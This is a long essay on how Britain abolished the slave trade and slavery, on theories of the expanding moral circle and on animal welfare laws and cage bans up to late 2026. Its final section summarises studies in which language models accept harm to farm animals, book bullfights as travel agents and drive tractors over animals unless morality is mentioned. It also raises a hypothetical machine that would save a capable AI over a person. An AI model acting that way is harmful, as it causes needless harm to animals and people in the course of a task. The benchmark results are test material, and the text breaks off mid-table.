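After the House of Commons rejected a bill against the slave trade in 1791, the pamphleteer William Fox urged people to stop buying sugar and rum from the West Indies. He calculated that a family using five pounds of sugar a week could save one person from slavery or death by abstaining for 21 months. This gave each family one victim to think about instead of a whole trade. Thomas Clarkson, who collected much of the campaign's evidence, estimated that 300,000 people joined the boycott. It didn't stop the trade, partly because planters had other customers.

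The Commons voted for abolition in 1792, but the House of Lords shelved the bill. War with revolutionary France then made conservatives afraid of reform in general, and the Commons narrowly defeated abolition bills six times between 1795 and 1805.

Only about thirty members of the Commons were firmly committed to abolition for religious reasons. Kaufmann and Pape attribute their eventual success to a "saintly logroll". Logrolling normally means trading votes, but the "Saints", as they were known, would not compromise on slavery and agreed on little else, so they had nothing to trade. The two main parties helped them anyway, because each wanted to look responsive to a popular cause. For conservatives, abolition was a safer concession than giving more people the vote, since its main effects would be overseas. In 1806 a government dominated by the more reform-minded Whigs took office, and it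 passed the ban on the slave trade the following year.

### Revolts in Saint-Domingue and Jamaica

Enslaved people had always resisted slavery. Christopher Leslie Brown, a historian at Columbia University, told 80,000 Hours that they ran away, killed the families who held them, and founded free settlements in the back country. Owners punished disobedience by cutting off an ear or an arm, so he finds it extraordinary that anyone rebelled.

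In August 1791 slaves revolted in Saint-Domingue, a French Caribbean colony with about half a million enslaved people and some 30,000 whites. It was the richest slave colony in the Americas. French officials there needed soldiers against Spanish and British invaders, so they declared the slaves free in 1793. The government in Paris extended this to its other colonies in 1794. British troops tried for five years to take Saint-Domingue, and thousands of them died, mostly of disease. In 1802 Napoleon sent an army to regain control and restored slavery elsewhere in the French empire. The former slaves defeated his army and founded Haiti in 1804.

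The slaves of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, did not need their owners' sympathy to become free. Planters had treated slaves like Hume's powerless creatures, but in Saint-Domingue they had overestimated the slaves' weakness. France was still powerful enough to make Haiti pay for its freedom. In 1825 France sent warships and demanded 150 million francs, largely to compensate the former owners.

The effect on British abolition is harder to judge. The revolt showed that slavery was dangerous for slaveholders, but it also gave their defenders years of stories about massacres. Kaufmann and Pape think abolition's association with revolutionary France set the British movement back more than ten years.

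A revolt in Jamaica had a clearer effect. Samuel Sharpe, an enslaved Baptist deacon, organized a strike in which slaves would refuse to go back to work after Christmas 1831 unless their owners paid them. The strike became an uprising of as many as 60,000 people, about a fifth of the island's slaves. The rebels burned estates and killed 14 white people. Soldiers, militiamen and courts killed more than 500 enslaved people in response, and hanged Sharpe in May 1832.

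Planters' militias also burned Methodist and Baptist chapels and tried to court-martial two missionaries. This disgusted many people in Britain, especially Methodists and Baptists, some of whom may have identified more easily with a persecuted missionary than with a slave. Although the rebels lost, their revolt also gave politicians a practical reason to act, because it made slavery look harder to maintain. In 1832 Thomas Fowell Buxton, who led the abolitionists in Parliament, warned the Commons that there would be civil war in the colonies if slavery continued.

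### The price of emancipation

Abolitionists had expected that planters who could no longer buy new captives would treat their slaves better. When planters didn't, the movement began campaigning for emancipation in 1823. The Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote to many more middle-class men. About 21 per cent of voters now belonged to Protestant churches outside the Church of England, such as the Methodists and Baptists, and these Dissenters strongly opposed slavery. Voters elected between 140 and 200 candidates who had pledged to support emancipation.

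Even so, it took another wave of petitions to get a bill. The Monthly Repository's *On Public Opinion As Shown By Petitions To Parliament* counted 4,603 petitions for abolition that had arrived by 24 May 1833, with about 1.2 million signatures. Only one petition, with 391 signatures, opposed immediate abolition.

The 1833 law gave the owners £20 million, about £25 for each person they held, and gave the slaves nothing. Most abolitionists objected that nobody could rightfully own a person, but the upper-class men who still dominated Parliament did not want to weaken property rights. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) puts the payment at about 5 per cent of Britain's annual output and defends it as the only peaceful and practical way to free the slaves. That may be true given what Parliament would have accepted at the time. But the sum reflects the political strength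 of property owners, and it doesn't show how little the planters would have taken if the alternative had been another revolt.

The slaves also had to compensate their owners, with their labour. In most of the colonies, only children under six became fully free when the law took effect in August 1834. Everyone else became an "apprentice", who had to work for the former owner without pay for up to 45 hours a week. For field workers this was to last until 1840. Owners treated apprentices no better than slaves, and the apprentices resisted working under coercion. Abolitionists started petitioning again, partly on the grounds that the country had paid £20 million and been cheated. The government ended apprenticeship in August 1838.

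### Did Britain abolish slavery because it no longer paid?

The historian Eric Williams gave an economic explanation of British abolition in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He argued that profits from slavery had helped finance British industry, but that the sugar islands declined after American independence. British industrialists had less use for the islands and resented the laws that protected their sugar from cheaper competitors. In his view, humanitarians won when they did because the economic interests behind slavery had weakened.

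Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that there was no such decline before 1807. The British West Indies' share of Britain's overseas trade peaked at 21 per cent in 1803–07. British ships carried 52 per cent of the captives who crossed the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies grew 55 per cent of the world's sugar in 1805–06, and both shares were rising. The decline came in the 35 years after the ban, when sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter while production in rival slave economies more than tripled.

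Kaufmann and Pape regard Williams's theory of decline as discredited. Howard Temperley, quoted by The Victorian Web, says Britain could have dominated the slave trade and produced more than Cuba and Brazil. The theory fits the 1833 act abolishing slavery better, since the islands were in trouble by then. But this was partly because British planters, unlike their rivals, had lost their supply of captives.

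Economic interest defeated the abolitionists in 1846. Until then, Britain had taxed foreign sugar more heavily than sugar from its own colonies, which cost consumers more than £5 million a year. After emancipation, the higher tax also protected sugar grown by free workers. After Parliament made the duties equal, Britons bought more slave-grown sugar, and planters in Brazil and Cuba bought more slaves. By the late 1840s, West Africa was exporting more than 78,000 captives a year.

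### What suppressing the trade cost

Britain also spent sixty years trying to stop other countries' slave trading. Kaufmann and Pape estimated the cost by adding up the losses they attributed to Britain's antislavery policy between 1808 and 1867, and expressing each as an average yearly share of national income:

| Loss | Share of national income |
|---|---|
| Naval patrols, diplomacy and courts | 0.05% |
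| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Slave trade, including goods sold to traders | 0.55% |
| Exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Shipping sugar | 0.23% |
| Higher sugar prices for consumers | 0.24% |

They give the total as 1.78 per cent, although the rows add up to 1.95. The figure for compensation looks right, because 5 per cent of one year's output spread over sixty years is about 0.08 per cent a year. But compensation and suppression together come to only 0.14 per cent. About three quarters of the total is business that Britain might have done if it had kept trading in slaves and slave-grown goods.

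Lost business is much harder to estimate than naval spending, because merchants who stopped trading in slaves could put their ships and money to other uses. If trade losses were a quarter of the figure in the table, the total would be about 0.8 per cent. That would still be a lot for a country to spend on strangers. Between 1975 and 1996, rich countries gave an average of 0.23 per cent of national income in aid that did not require the recipient to buy the donor's goods.

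About 5,000 Britons also died in the campaign, mostly from disease. Sullivan, in *Britain's War Against the Slave Trade*, counts around 2,000 deaths, but he includes only seamen in the West Africa Squadron, while Kaufmann and Pape also include soldiers and officials.

British patrols seized some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, but traders shipped roughly 2.1 million enslaved people across the Atlantic between 1811 and 1850. Slavers could often escape by flying the flag of a country that did not let the British search its ships. The biggest breakthrough came in 1850, when British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships, and Brazil began to enforce its own ban on the trade.

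### Conscience, religion and reputation

The economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan studied Parliament's votes on whether to end the naval patrols, which brought Britain no direct economic benefit. According to Marginal Revolution, they found that ideology best explained support for the patrols.

But the abolitionists had motives besides sympathy for slaves. Many believed that God punished whole nations for their sins, and some saw the loss of the American colonies in 1783 as such a punishment. Dissenters also resented the Church of England, which had legal privileges over them and owned two slave plantations in Barbados. They saw slavery as one part of a corrupt system that also oppressed them at home. Kaufmann and Pape think this explains why they would accept such high costs, since people who feared for their country's soul wouldn't worry much about the price of sugar. They add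 that Dissenters generally knew little about African cultures and had little respect for them.

In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown emphasizes reputation and traces the abolition movement's timing to the American Revolution and its aftermath. During the war, the British and the Americans accused each other of hypocrisy about slavery. Abolition offered Britons a way to regain their moral standing, which Brown calls *Moral Capital* in the title of his book on the subject.

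The slaves freed in 1838 were free regardless of British voters' motives, but those motives help predict whom such a movement would help next. People who want to save their nation from God's anger will help whomever their church tells them to, while people who want to restore their country's reputation will help those whose mistreatment embarrasses it.

### Was abolition likely or lucky?

Brown thinks abolition was "very unlikely" given the world of the eighteenth century, though he says nobody can prove it. Slavery was ancient and widespread, and slave labour in the Americas was still profitable. He knows of no slave traders or slaveholding society that simply decided to stop. He also thinks abolition had to seem useful to important people, because moral ideals alone were not enough.

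The philosopher William MacAskill relied heavily on Brown's work in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), which argues that the moral values of the future could depend on what people do now. In an interview quoted by *Reclaiming Moral Capital*, he called abolition "at least arguably" an example of this. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) says that almost all recent scholarship at least implies that mass opposition to slavery was not inevitable.

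Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* objects that MacAskill gives too much credit to people who changed others' minds, and too little to slave revolts, war and payments to slave owners. That is a fair complaint about how slavery ended, since it took a war to end it in the United States. But it doesn't make abolition look more inevitable, because wars and revolts can be lost.

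Other historians see a broader trend behind abolition. Thomas Haskell argued in 1985 that people learned from the growth of markets to plan ahead, keep promises and think about the distant effects of their actions. As they came to believe they could relieve suffering far away, he argued, they began to feel responsible for it. This could help explain why antislavery movements appeared in several commercial societies around the same time. Denmark banned its slave trade before Britain did, and several northern American states began to end slavery in the 1780s. But commerce had also created the Atlantic slave trade, and the Dutch, among the most commercial people in Europe, produced no comparable movement.

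Later abolitions are poor evidence of a trend, because many of them were not independent of Britain's. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with eliminating about 80 per cent of the Atlantic slave trade. If Britain had kept trading, Brazil and Cuba would have had much less reason to stop.

Abolition could also have been unlikely at any particular time but likely eventually. Suppose, for illustration, that a successful movement had a one in ten chance of arising in each generation. The chance of at least one arising within ten generations would be about 65 per cent. But slavery had lasted for thousands of years without any movement to abolish it everywhere, so the chance must have been far lower for most of that time. Abolition could be reversed, too. Napoleon restored slavery eight years after France abolished it, and in the twentieth century Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union used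 millions of forced labourers in industrial economies.

### Theories of the moral circle

The Irish historian W. E. H. Lecky called Britain's crusade against slavery one of the "three or four perfectly virtuous acts" in the history of nations. In the same book, published in 1869, he wrote that people's kindness at first extends only to their families, then gradually to their class, their nation, all humanity and finally animals. Gwern notes in *The Narrowing Circle* that the philosopher Peter Singer opened his book *The Expanding Circle* (1981) with this passage. A person's moral circle consists of the beings whose interests that person counts for those beings' own sake.

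Singer thinks evolution gave people concern for their relatives and for those who return favours, and that reasoning extended this concern to others. People who live in a group have to justify their conduct to each other. A man who says he should have more food because he wants it will persuade nobody, so he has to give a reason that others could accept, such as having done more of the work. Once people are used to giving impartial reasons, some notice that their group is one among many, and that outsiders have no reason to accept its claim to special treatment. The same argument applies to species, because an animal's pain is bad for the animal whatever its species. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator because it can carry people further than they meant to go.

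British history supports part of this theory. Impartial reasoning seems to have persuaded most Britons that slavery was wrong, but that belief did not make them act. Slaveholders also used reasoning to argue that slavery was right.

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell offer a different explanation in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018). They think evolution gave humans a morality that adjusts to circumstances. People tend to become suspicious and exclusive when they face hostile outsiders, infectious disease or scarcity, but when they are safe and have enough, they can extend moral concern to strangers and even animals. Exclusion can therefore return if conditions get worse, or if a politician convinces people that harmless outsiders are dangerous.

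The timing of British abolition gives Buchanan and Powell's theory mixed support. Fear of revolution helped block reform in the 1790s, and the ban on the slave trade passed after the victory at Trafalgar had made Britain safer from invasion. But emancipation followed a depression, poor harvests and riots. Buchanan and Powell could reply that the relevant threat is from the people who might be included in moral concern. Slaves in Jamaica didn't threaten voters in Manchester, but they had good reason to rebel against the planters who lived among them.

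Gwern makes a similar point about traitors. The United States has not executed anyone for treason in decades. He suspects that this is because the country has little to fear from traitors, rather than because it has grown more merciful, and that it would kill them again if it were in real danger.

### Measuring moral concern

Charlie Crimston and colleagues tried to measure the size of people's moral circles in *Moral Expansiveness* (2016). Their questionnaire lists 30 beings and things, including relatives, foreigners, criminals, animals, plants and parts of the natural environment. People place each one in an inner circle of concern, an outer circle, the fringes or outside altogether, for 3, 2, 1 or 0 points, so total scores range from 0 to 90. People with higher scores said they were more willing to die to save others, including members of other groups and animals, and reported more volunteering.

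A single total can hide large differences. One person might score 45 by caring deeply about all humans and nothing else, while another reaches 45 by caring a little about everything. The scale also stops at zero, though *Beyond the Expanding Circle* points out that people have sometimes given beings negative weight, as when they consider it good in itself to destroy an enemy in war. It also argues that much moral progress gave more weight to people already inside the circle. Few societies thought women counted for nothing, for example, but many gave their interests less weight than men's.

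The questionnaire can't show whether moral circles have grown since the eighteenth century, because nobody gave it to people then. It also records what people say, which can differ from what they do. Someone can put chickens in the outer circle and still eat them.

### Circles that shrank, and beings still outside

Gwern thinks the theory of an expanding circle of moral concern looks right partly because its supporters ignore beings that have dropped out of it. Ancient Greeks and Romans gave gods food, property and a say in affairs of state. Modern people give them almost nothing, even in countries where most people are religious. Snakes were once sacred in many places and are now seen as ordinary animals. Supporters of the theory don't count these changes as moral losses, because they think there was nothing sacred there to begin with.

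A person who stops sacrificing to Apollo because he no longer believes in him has changed his mind about a fact, and if Apollo doesn't exist, nobody has been harmed. Gwern's argument is more troubling when the being excluded from moral concern is real. A meat eater who decides that cows feel very little also thinks he is judging a fact, but experiments on the meat paradox suggest that appetite can influence such conclusions.

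Slavery also continues, though no country now openly permits it. The International Labour Organization, the human rights group Walk Free and the International Organization for Migration estimated that 49.6 million people were in modern slavery on any given day in 2021, about 27.6 million in forced labour and 22 million in forced marriages. The total is roughly four times the number of captives who left Africa in the Atlantic trade.

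The comparison is rough, because few of today's victims are legally property. Many are in debt to an employer or can't leave because the employer has taken their passports. The world's population is also about eight times larger than in 1800. The estimate comes partly from household surveys, which can miss people whose employers keep them hidden. But criminals and some governments still profit from forced labour, long after the arguments for legal slavery were rejected.

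The growth of animal farming is harder to reconcile with an expanding circle, because most people take part in it and it is legal. People slaughtered between six and seven billion chickens in 1961, or about two per person. They now slaughter more than 70 billion a year, or about nine per person. Much of this growth happened in countries that were becoming richer and safer. Buchanan and Powell expect concern to widen under those conditions, but the same conditions also allow more people to afford meat.

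## Animal welfare laws that regulate use without ending it

Many of the countries that slaughter these billions of animals also have laws against treating them cruelly. Such laws usually forbid causing unnecessary suffering but let people decide what to use animals for. A farmer may confine a pig and kill it for bacon, for example, but may not beat it for fun. This is amelioration, which means making a practice less cruel while keeping it.

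### What counts as necessary suffering

The British Parliament passed one of the first national animal welfare laws in 1822. Martin's Act, named after the Irish MP Richard Martin, set a fine of up to £5 for anyone who "wantonly and cruelly" beat or ill-treated horses, sheep or cattle, but it was still legal to slaughter them. Two years later, Martin and the abolitionists William Wilberforce and Thomas Fowell Buxton helped found the society that became the RSPCA.

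Judges had to work out when suffering was necessary. In *Ford v. Wiley* (1889), an English court ruled against a farmer who had sawn the horns off full-grown cattle because hornless ones were easier to keep together and sold for more. The judges held that the pain had to be in reasonable proportion to the purpose, and that a better price did not justify this much pain. Courts in Scotland and Ireland had allowed the same operation. The English ruling shows that the test can restrain farmers, at least when they can produce the same beef another way, but the judges did not ask whether people needed beef.

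The Animal Welfare Act 2006, which covers England and Wales, bans causing animals unnecessary suffering. To decide whether suffering was unnecessary, courts consider whether the person who caused it had a legitimate purpose and whether the suffering was proportionate to that purpose. The ban does not apply to killing an animal humanely.

American law leaves out most farmed animals. The Humane Methods of Slaughter Act of 1958 requires slaughterhouses to make livestock insensible to pain before killing them, but the Department of Agriculture does not count poultry as livestock under the act. Chickens make up more than nine in ten of the land animals Americans slaughter.

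Most US states exempt customary farming practices from their cruelty laws, so a practice can become lawful because enough farmers follow it. New Jersey's agriculture department went further and declared any routine practice humane if veterinary or agricultural colleges commonly taught it. The state's supreme court struck down that rule in 2008 because a practice can be routine without being humane.

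### Cage bans in late 2026

Cage bans are stricter than general cruelty laws because they forbid a method even where it is customary and profitable. In 1999 the European Union banned battery cages, which gave each hen less space than a sheet of A4 paper, but gave farmers until 2012 to comply. Many switched to "enriched" cages, which hold 40 to 80 birds and have perches, litter and a nest area. Buzzanca says in *RSPCA Cymru welcomes ‘huge step’ as caged hen consultation launched* that these cages give each hen only 9 per cent more space.

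About 1.4 million Europeans then supported a petition to ban cages for several species, and in 2021 the European Commission promised to propose a law by the end of 2023. It missed the deadline and set no new one. On 25 November 2026 the General Court of the European Union ruled that this was unlawful (*European citizens’ initiative ‘End the Cage Age’*, 2026). The ruling doesn't require a ban, and the Commission must set a new timetable only as long as it still intends to act.

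FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* describes a leaked draft of the proposal, expected from the Commission on 9 December. New egg farms would have to be cage-free within a year of the law taking effect, but existing ones would have twelve years to convert. About 135 million hens in the EU, or 34.5 per cent, lived in enriched cages in 2025. If farmers replaced their hens every eighteen months and none converted before the deadline, about a billion more hens would live in cages before then. The Commission plans a proposal for pigs in the second quarter of 2027, but campaigners quoted in *EU-Kommission wegen Untätigkeit bei Käfighaltung verurteilt*, a German news agency report, say calves, rabbits, ducks, geese and quails still have no timetable.

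In the United States the main dispute is over California's Proposition 12, which 63 per cent of voters approved in 2018. It requires that breeding pigs, veal calves and laying hens have room to turn around, lie down and stretch their limbs. It also applies to eggs, veal and pork from other states, so a pig farmer in Iowa must comply to sell to Californians. The Supreme Court upheld the law by five votes to four in 2023.

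Pork producers then asked Congress to override Proposition 12. Representative Ashley Hinson of Iowa argues in Barnett (2026), *Hinson bullish Senate will keep 'Save Our Bacon Act' in Farm Bill*, that farmers have a right to sell across state lines. The House passed her provision as part of a farm bill in April 2026, by 224 votes to 200. SAN's *The $30M fight over pigs, pork and state power* reports that the Senate's draft in June left it out because the chairman of the agriculture committee did not expect any Democrat to vote for it. Proposition 12 was still in force in late August, according to Millstein (2026), *Proposition 12 Is the Animal Welfare Law With Nine Lives*.

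The British government has proposed a faster timetable than the EU's. *Cage Reform* (2026), a consultation paper from Defra, the farming ministry, proposes banning new hen cages from 2027 and all hen cages from 2032. Ministers have promised a decision before the end of 2026. They have also said they will phase out farrowing crates, which confine a sow around the time she gives birth and are too narrow for her to turn in. Farmers use the crates to keep sows from crushing their piglets. A consultation on how to replace them has not begun, and Compassion in World Farming's *Help End the Cage Age for mother pigs* warns that one option would still allow crates for up to ten days at a time.

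### The price of letting a hen out of a cage

About 65 per cent of hens in the EU now live outside cages. In Britain, 83 per cent of the eggs passing through packing stations in the third quarter of 2025 came from cage-free hens. Supermarkets have contributed by promising to stop selling eggs from caged hens.

Defra's *Ban the keeping of laying hens, pullets and breeder layers in cages* (2026) estimates what the rest of the change would cost. Thirteen experts also scored each system for welfare, with 100 as the best possible:

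| | Enriched cage | Barn | Free range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of producing a dozen eggs, without housing | 70p | 84p | 96p |
| Welfare score | 32 | 44 | 51 |

Someone who eats 200 eggs a year could therefore cover the extra running costs of barn eggs for about £2.40, or of free-range eggs for £4.40. Converting a cage shed adds about £19 a hen, and a new building adds £42. Spread over ten years, with each hen laying 300 eggs a year, that is roughly 8p or 17p a dozen before interest. In shops, the cheapest barn eggs cost 24p a dozen, or 7 per cent, more than caged eggs in August 2025.

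The leaked European draft gives a much lower estimate for ending cages, equivalent to about 2.4 euro cents a dozen. That figure may be an average that includes eggs already produced without cages. The cost in California was higher at first. The economists Conner Mullally and Jayson Lusk found in 2018 that an earlier set of space rules for hens raised egg prices there by about a fifth on average over roughly the first twenty months, though the effect had shrunk considerably by the end of that period.

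These are small sums for most shoppers, but a farmer with 50,000 caged hens would have to spend £950,000 to convert his sheds. Only about 120 British farms with more than 350 hens still use cages. Their owners have far more reason to lobby than any shopper does, which may help explain why governments allow such long transitions.

A ban stops crueller farms from undercutting kinder ones only if it covers imports. The NFU, the main farmers' union in England and Wales, says Britain's ban would lead to more imported eggs, some from hens in battery cages. Defra concedes that food manufacturers might keep using imported eggs from caged hens. Proposition 12 avoids this problem by regulating sales, and the leaked European draft reportedly includes comparable standards for imported poultry products.

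The welfare scores show only a modest improvement. A free-range hen scores about half the maximum, and she is still slaughtered when she stops laying enough eggs. Some studies find more broken breastbones and injurious pecking among cage-free hens than among caged ones. Early cage-free flocks also had higher death rates, but the gap closed as farmers gained experience.

Defra expects the ban's benefits to be worth £375 million over twenty years and its costs £125 million. The only benefits it counts are what households said they would pay for better hen welfare, so the hens' interests count only if people are willing to pay for them. The answers were also hypothetical. Poorer households spend about £24 a year on eggs, but their answers implied that they would pay another £33 a year to move hens from cages to barns. The benefits would still cover the costs if households would really pay only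 a third of what they said.

### Francione and the reformers

Gary Francione, an American legal scholar, thinks animal advocates should not campaign for reforms like these. In *Animals, Property, and the Law* (1995) he argued that because the law treats animals as property, courts assume that owners may use them. When a court weighs a hen's interests against her owner's, it counts almost any suffering that helps him produce eggs as necessary. In *Rain Without Thunder* (1996) he argued that industries mostly accept reforms that cost them little or increase their profits, and that the reforms reassure people who might otherwise have given up animal products. He agrees that less suffering is better than more, but he wants campaigners to spend their time persuading people to become vegan.

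The newsletter *The Problem Was Never Just the Cage* (HERBIVORE CLUB, 2026) makes a similar argument about the British plan, which it says puts only "the dimensions of the cage" in question.

The British egg figures give Francione some support. By Defra's figures, farmers make about 3.4p on a free-range egg and 2.7p on a caged one, before paying for buildings. But if converting were so profitable, the remaining cage farmers would presumably have done it already. The pork industry's long fight against Proposition 12 also suggests that producers don't see every welfare law as good for business.

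The political theorist Robert Garner defended reform in *The Animal Rights Debate* (2010), a book he wrote with Francione. He thinks most people will not accept an end to animal farming soon, and that refusing to improve conditions in the meantime abandons the animals alive now. Reformers also expect one change to lead to another. In The Brussels Times' *The EU's Livestock Strategy*, supporters of the European plan call ending cages "only the beginning" and already want new rules on breeding, crowding and painful mutilations.

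#### Complacency or momentum

Jamie Harris, Ali Ladak and Maya Mathur tested whether welfare reforms make people complacent. In a randomized experiment published in 2022, they gave Americans information about reforms and found little sign that it weakened or strengthened participants' overall opposition to animal farming. The experiment may have missed slower effects, because reading a short text is very different from living for years under a reformed law.

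Studies suggest that publicity about animal welfare changes what people buy. Jayson Lusk found that demand for cage-free and organic eggs rose in California around the 2008 vote on an earlier cage measure, while demand for ordinary eggs fell. Glynn Tonsor and Nicole Olynk reported in 2011 that media attention to animal welfare slightly reduced American demand for pork and poultry. Neither study separates the effect of a reform from the effect of the campaign for it, but both are evidence against the idea that such campaigns mainly reassure people.

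British voters remained concerned about cages after the battery ban. In a 2020 poll, 77 per cent supported banning all farm cages, and petitions against them gathered enough signatures for parliamentary debates in 2020, 2022 and 2025. But British egg production has recently grown by about 1 per cent a year. The evidence fits both the reformers' claim that one welfare law can lead to a stricter one and Francione's claim that such laws leave the use of animals intact.

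The investments farmers make to comply can help or hinder later reforms. Farmers who bought enriched cages to replace battery cages could take ten to fifteen years to recover the cost, which gave them a reason to resist the next ban. But farmers who rebuilt their barns to comply with Proposition 12 would lose out if Congress overrode it. The New Lede's *Controversial Farm Bill measure targeting state animal laws heads to Senate showdown* reports that senators used this to argue for keeping the law.

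### The British attempt to make slavery milder

Reformers can point out that the British government tried to improve the treatment of slaves before it abolished slavery. In May 1823 Buxton asked the House of Commons to commit to ending slavery gradually. The foreign secretary, George Canning, persuaded it to adopt milder resolutions about improving the slaves' condition first. The government then urged the colonies to stop flogging women, keep a record of punishments and stop selling family members apart. It also wanted courts to hear evidence from some slaves and owners to let slaves buy their freedom.

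Britain could impose these rules in colonies it governed directly, such as Trinidad, but planters controlled the elected assemblies in Jamaica and Barbados. The assemblies denounced the proposals as interference and rejected, delayed or weakened many of them. In August 1823 slaves in Demerara, now part of Guyana, heard rumours of the new policy. Many believed that the king had freed them and that their owners were hiding it. Thousands rebelled, and soldiers and courts killed well over a hundred of them.

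By the early 1830s the leading abolitionists had given up on gradual improvement and were demanding immediate emancipation, which Parliament voted for in 1833. Amelioration seems to have helped bring about abolition largely because it failed. When asked to make reforms, the planters refused even to stop flogging women, which made it hard to believe that they would ever end slavery themselves. If they had accepted the reforms, slavery might have lasted longer, because they could have defended it as kind, as slaveholders in the American South did.

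The comparison between enslaved people and farm animals is weak because enslaved people could act on their own behalf, as they did when they rebelled in Demerara and later in Jamaica. Hens cannot know that voters have passed Proposition 12 or make farmers obey it.

Enslaved people could also describe what had happened to them. Mary Prince, who had been enslaved in Bermuda and Antigua, published her life story in London in 1831, and abolitionists used it in their campaign. Hens can't tell us whether a barn is good enough. Scientists can measure their broken bones and test what they will work to reach, but people still decide how much the results matter.

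Slaves in 1823 could not vote, and neither can animals today. But after emancipation, some freedmen in Jamaica qualified to vote and could help defend their freedom. Animals will always depend on human voters, who can repeal any protection they have granted. Most of those voters also eat meat and eggs, whereas few British voters in 1833 owned slaves.

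## What language models trained on human writing do with animals

Language models learn from a great deal of human writing about animals, including recipes, hunting forums and farming manuals as well as animal rights pamphlets. A model could therefore absorb human attitudes to animals along with grammar and facts.

Language models are only indirectly relevant to the argument about humanlike AGI, because that argument concerns a machine with copies of human drives, and nobody has put such copies into a language model. A model has never wanted meat or lived off anyone's labour, so its behaviour can show whether human excuses for harm survive in a machine that gains nothing from the harm, but not what happens when sympathy conflicts with appetite.

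### Recognizing speciesism and accepting it

Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Speciesism in AI*, gave 17 language models 1,003 statements that treat animals as things to use, such as praise for a pigskin jacket. On average the models classified 86 per cent of the statements as speciesist but called only 34 per cent morally wrong.

The first figure is less impressive than it looks, because every statement in the set was speciesist and a model that always answered yes would have scored 100 per cent. The second is a failing only if wearing pigskin is wrong, and most people don't think it is. The differences between uses of animals are more informative. The models condemned 49 per cent of the statements about fur, 38 per cent about hunting, 30 per cent about leather and 28 per cent about meat, which is roughly the order in which Western opinion ranks them.

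The researchers also asked four models to continue phrases about killing, processing or eating an animal. When the animal was a pig, cow or chicken, the models went along with the phrase 59 per cent of the time and rationalized the violence in 19 per cent of their answers. When it was a cat, dog or dolphin, they refused 95 per cent of the time and almost never rationalized. One model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, also objected to most of the prompts about farm animals.

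Meat eaters make the same distinction, but appetite can't explain why language models make it. The models probably learned it from text in which people discuss pork calmly and dog meat with horror. Jotautaitė and colleagues suspect that later training to suit human preferences also contributes, though they didn't test either explanation.

### Intelligence and species

Seven models also answered questions that psychologists had asked people. Most expressed less speciesism than Americans did on a standard questionnaire. But in a hypothetical where they could save only one of two sinking boats, they nearly always chose one human over as many as a hundred dogs or pigs, a stronger preference than adults or children had shown.

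A third set of questions, in which a human and a chimpanzee were both dying and there was medicine for only one, may explain the apparent contradiction. People favoured the human even when the chimpanzee had greater cognitive abilities. The models had no preference when the two had equal abilities, and five of the seven favoured the chimpanzee when it was more capable. The models may have saved the humans in the boats because they assumed that humans are cleverer than dogs and pigs.

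Ranking beings by cognitive ability would be bad for people living beside a more capable machine. Suppose a person and a very capable AI system both depended on the same failing power supply, and another machine had to choose which to save. A machine that ranked them by cognitive ability would save the AI system, while one that had learned ordinary human speciesism, which has been so bad for chimpanzees, would save the person.

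I wouldn't draw strong conclusions from this yet. The questions emphasized cognitive ability and gave little other information about the patients, and Jotautaitė and colleagues point out that models might have responded to an irrelevant trait in the same way. The questionnaires were probably also in the models' training data. Choosing whom to rescue is also different from deciding whom one may exploit.

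### Booking a bullfight

What a model says about animals may differ from what it does when it can act. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as travel agents. In each of 13 scenarios, a customer asked for an outing without mentioning animal welfare, and the model searched six to eight options, at least one of which exploited animals, and bought tickets. For example, the options for a customer in Seville who wanted an authentic local spectacle included a bullfight, a flamenco show and a rooftop tour of the cathedral.

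A model choosing at random would have picked an animal-friendly option 65 per cent of the time. Nine of the ten models did so significantly less often, and the lowest two, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2, did so 19 per cent of the time. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, picked one 64.7 per cent of the time, about the same as chance.

The researchers deliberately wrote the harmful option to fit the customer's request best, so low scores don't show that the models preferred cruelty. An agent that always booked the closest match and gave animals no thought would score about zero, far below chance, so even 19 per cent might reflect some restraint. Low scores therefore mix indifference to animals with attention to the customer's request. A comparison with human travel agents would help to separate the two, but the researchers haven't made one yet.

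They then changed the model's employer from a neutral booking service to a firm that said it favoured trips good for "the people, animals, and places" they touch. The share of animal-friendly bookings rose by 17 to 77 percentage points, depending on the model, and by 48 on average. So the models could tell which trips harmed animals, but most gave this little weight until their employer said it cared.

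Their choices also varied widely between similar outings. Overall, the ten models chose the animal-friendly option 83 per cent of the time when the harmful option was a dolphin swim in Hawaii, and 1 per cent of the time when it was a marine park in Orlando. The models tended to avoid an activity more when welfare criticism made up a larger share of public discussion about it (a correlation of 0.58). This is weak evidence, since there were only 13 scenarios, but it is consistent with models repeating objections that people often make. People complain more about harm to people than about harm to camels, so a machine that learned its concern from text would probably treat people better than camels.

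### Animals in front of a tractor

In the travel test, the model had to notice the harm for itself. In *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026), the harm is obvious and avoiding it takes fuel. Copies of a model drive two tractors that bring in corn across a pasture. When an animal blocks the way, the tractor stops, and the model can drive over the animal without penalty or go around it, which usually takes two units of fuel out of about two hundred. Hitting a rock damages the tractor and wastes fuel. All nine models avoided nearly all the rocks, so they evidently understood the choice.

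One version of the instructions said that the crew would be scored on its harvest, its teamwork and its morality, without defining morality. The other left morality out. These are the shares of encounters in which each model drove over the animal:

| Model | Morality mentioned | Morality not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
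| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.8% | no comparable result |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 88.8% | 92.2% |
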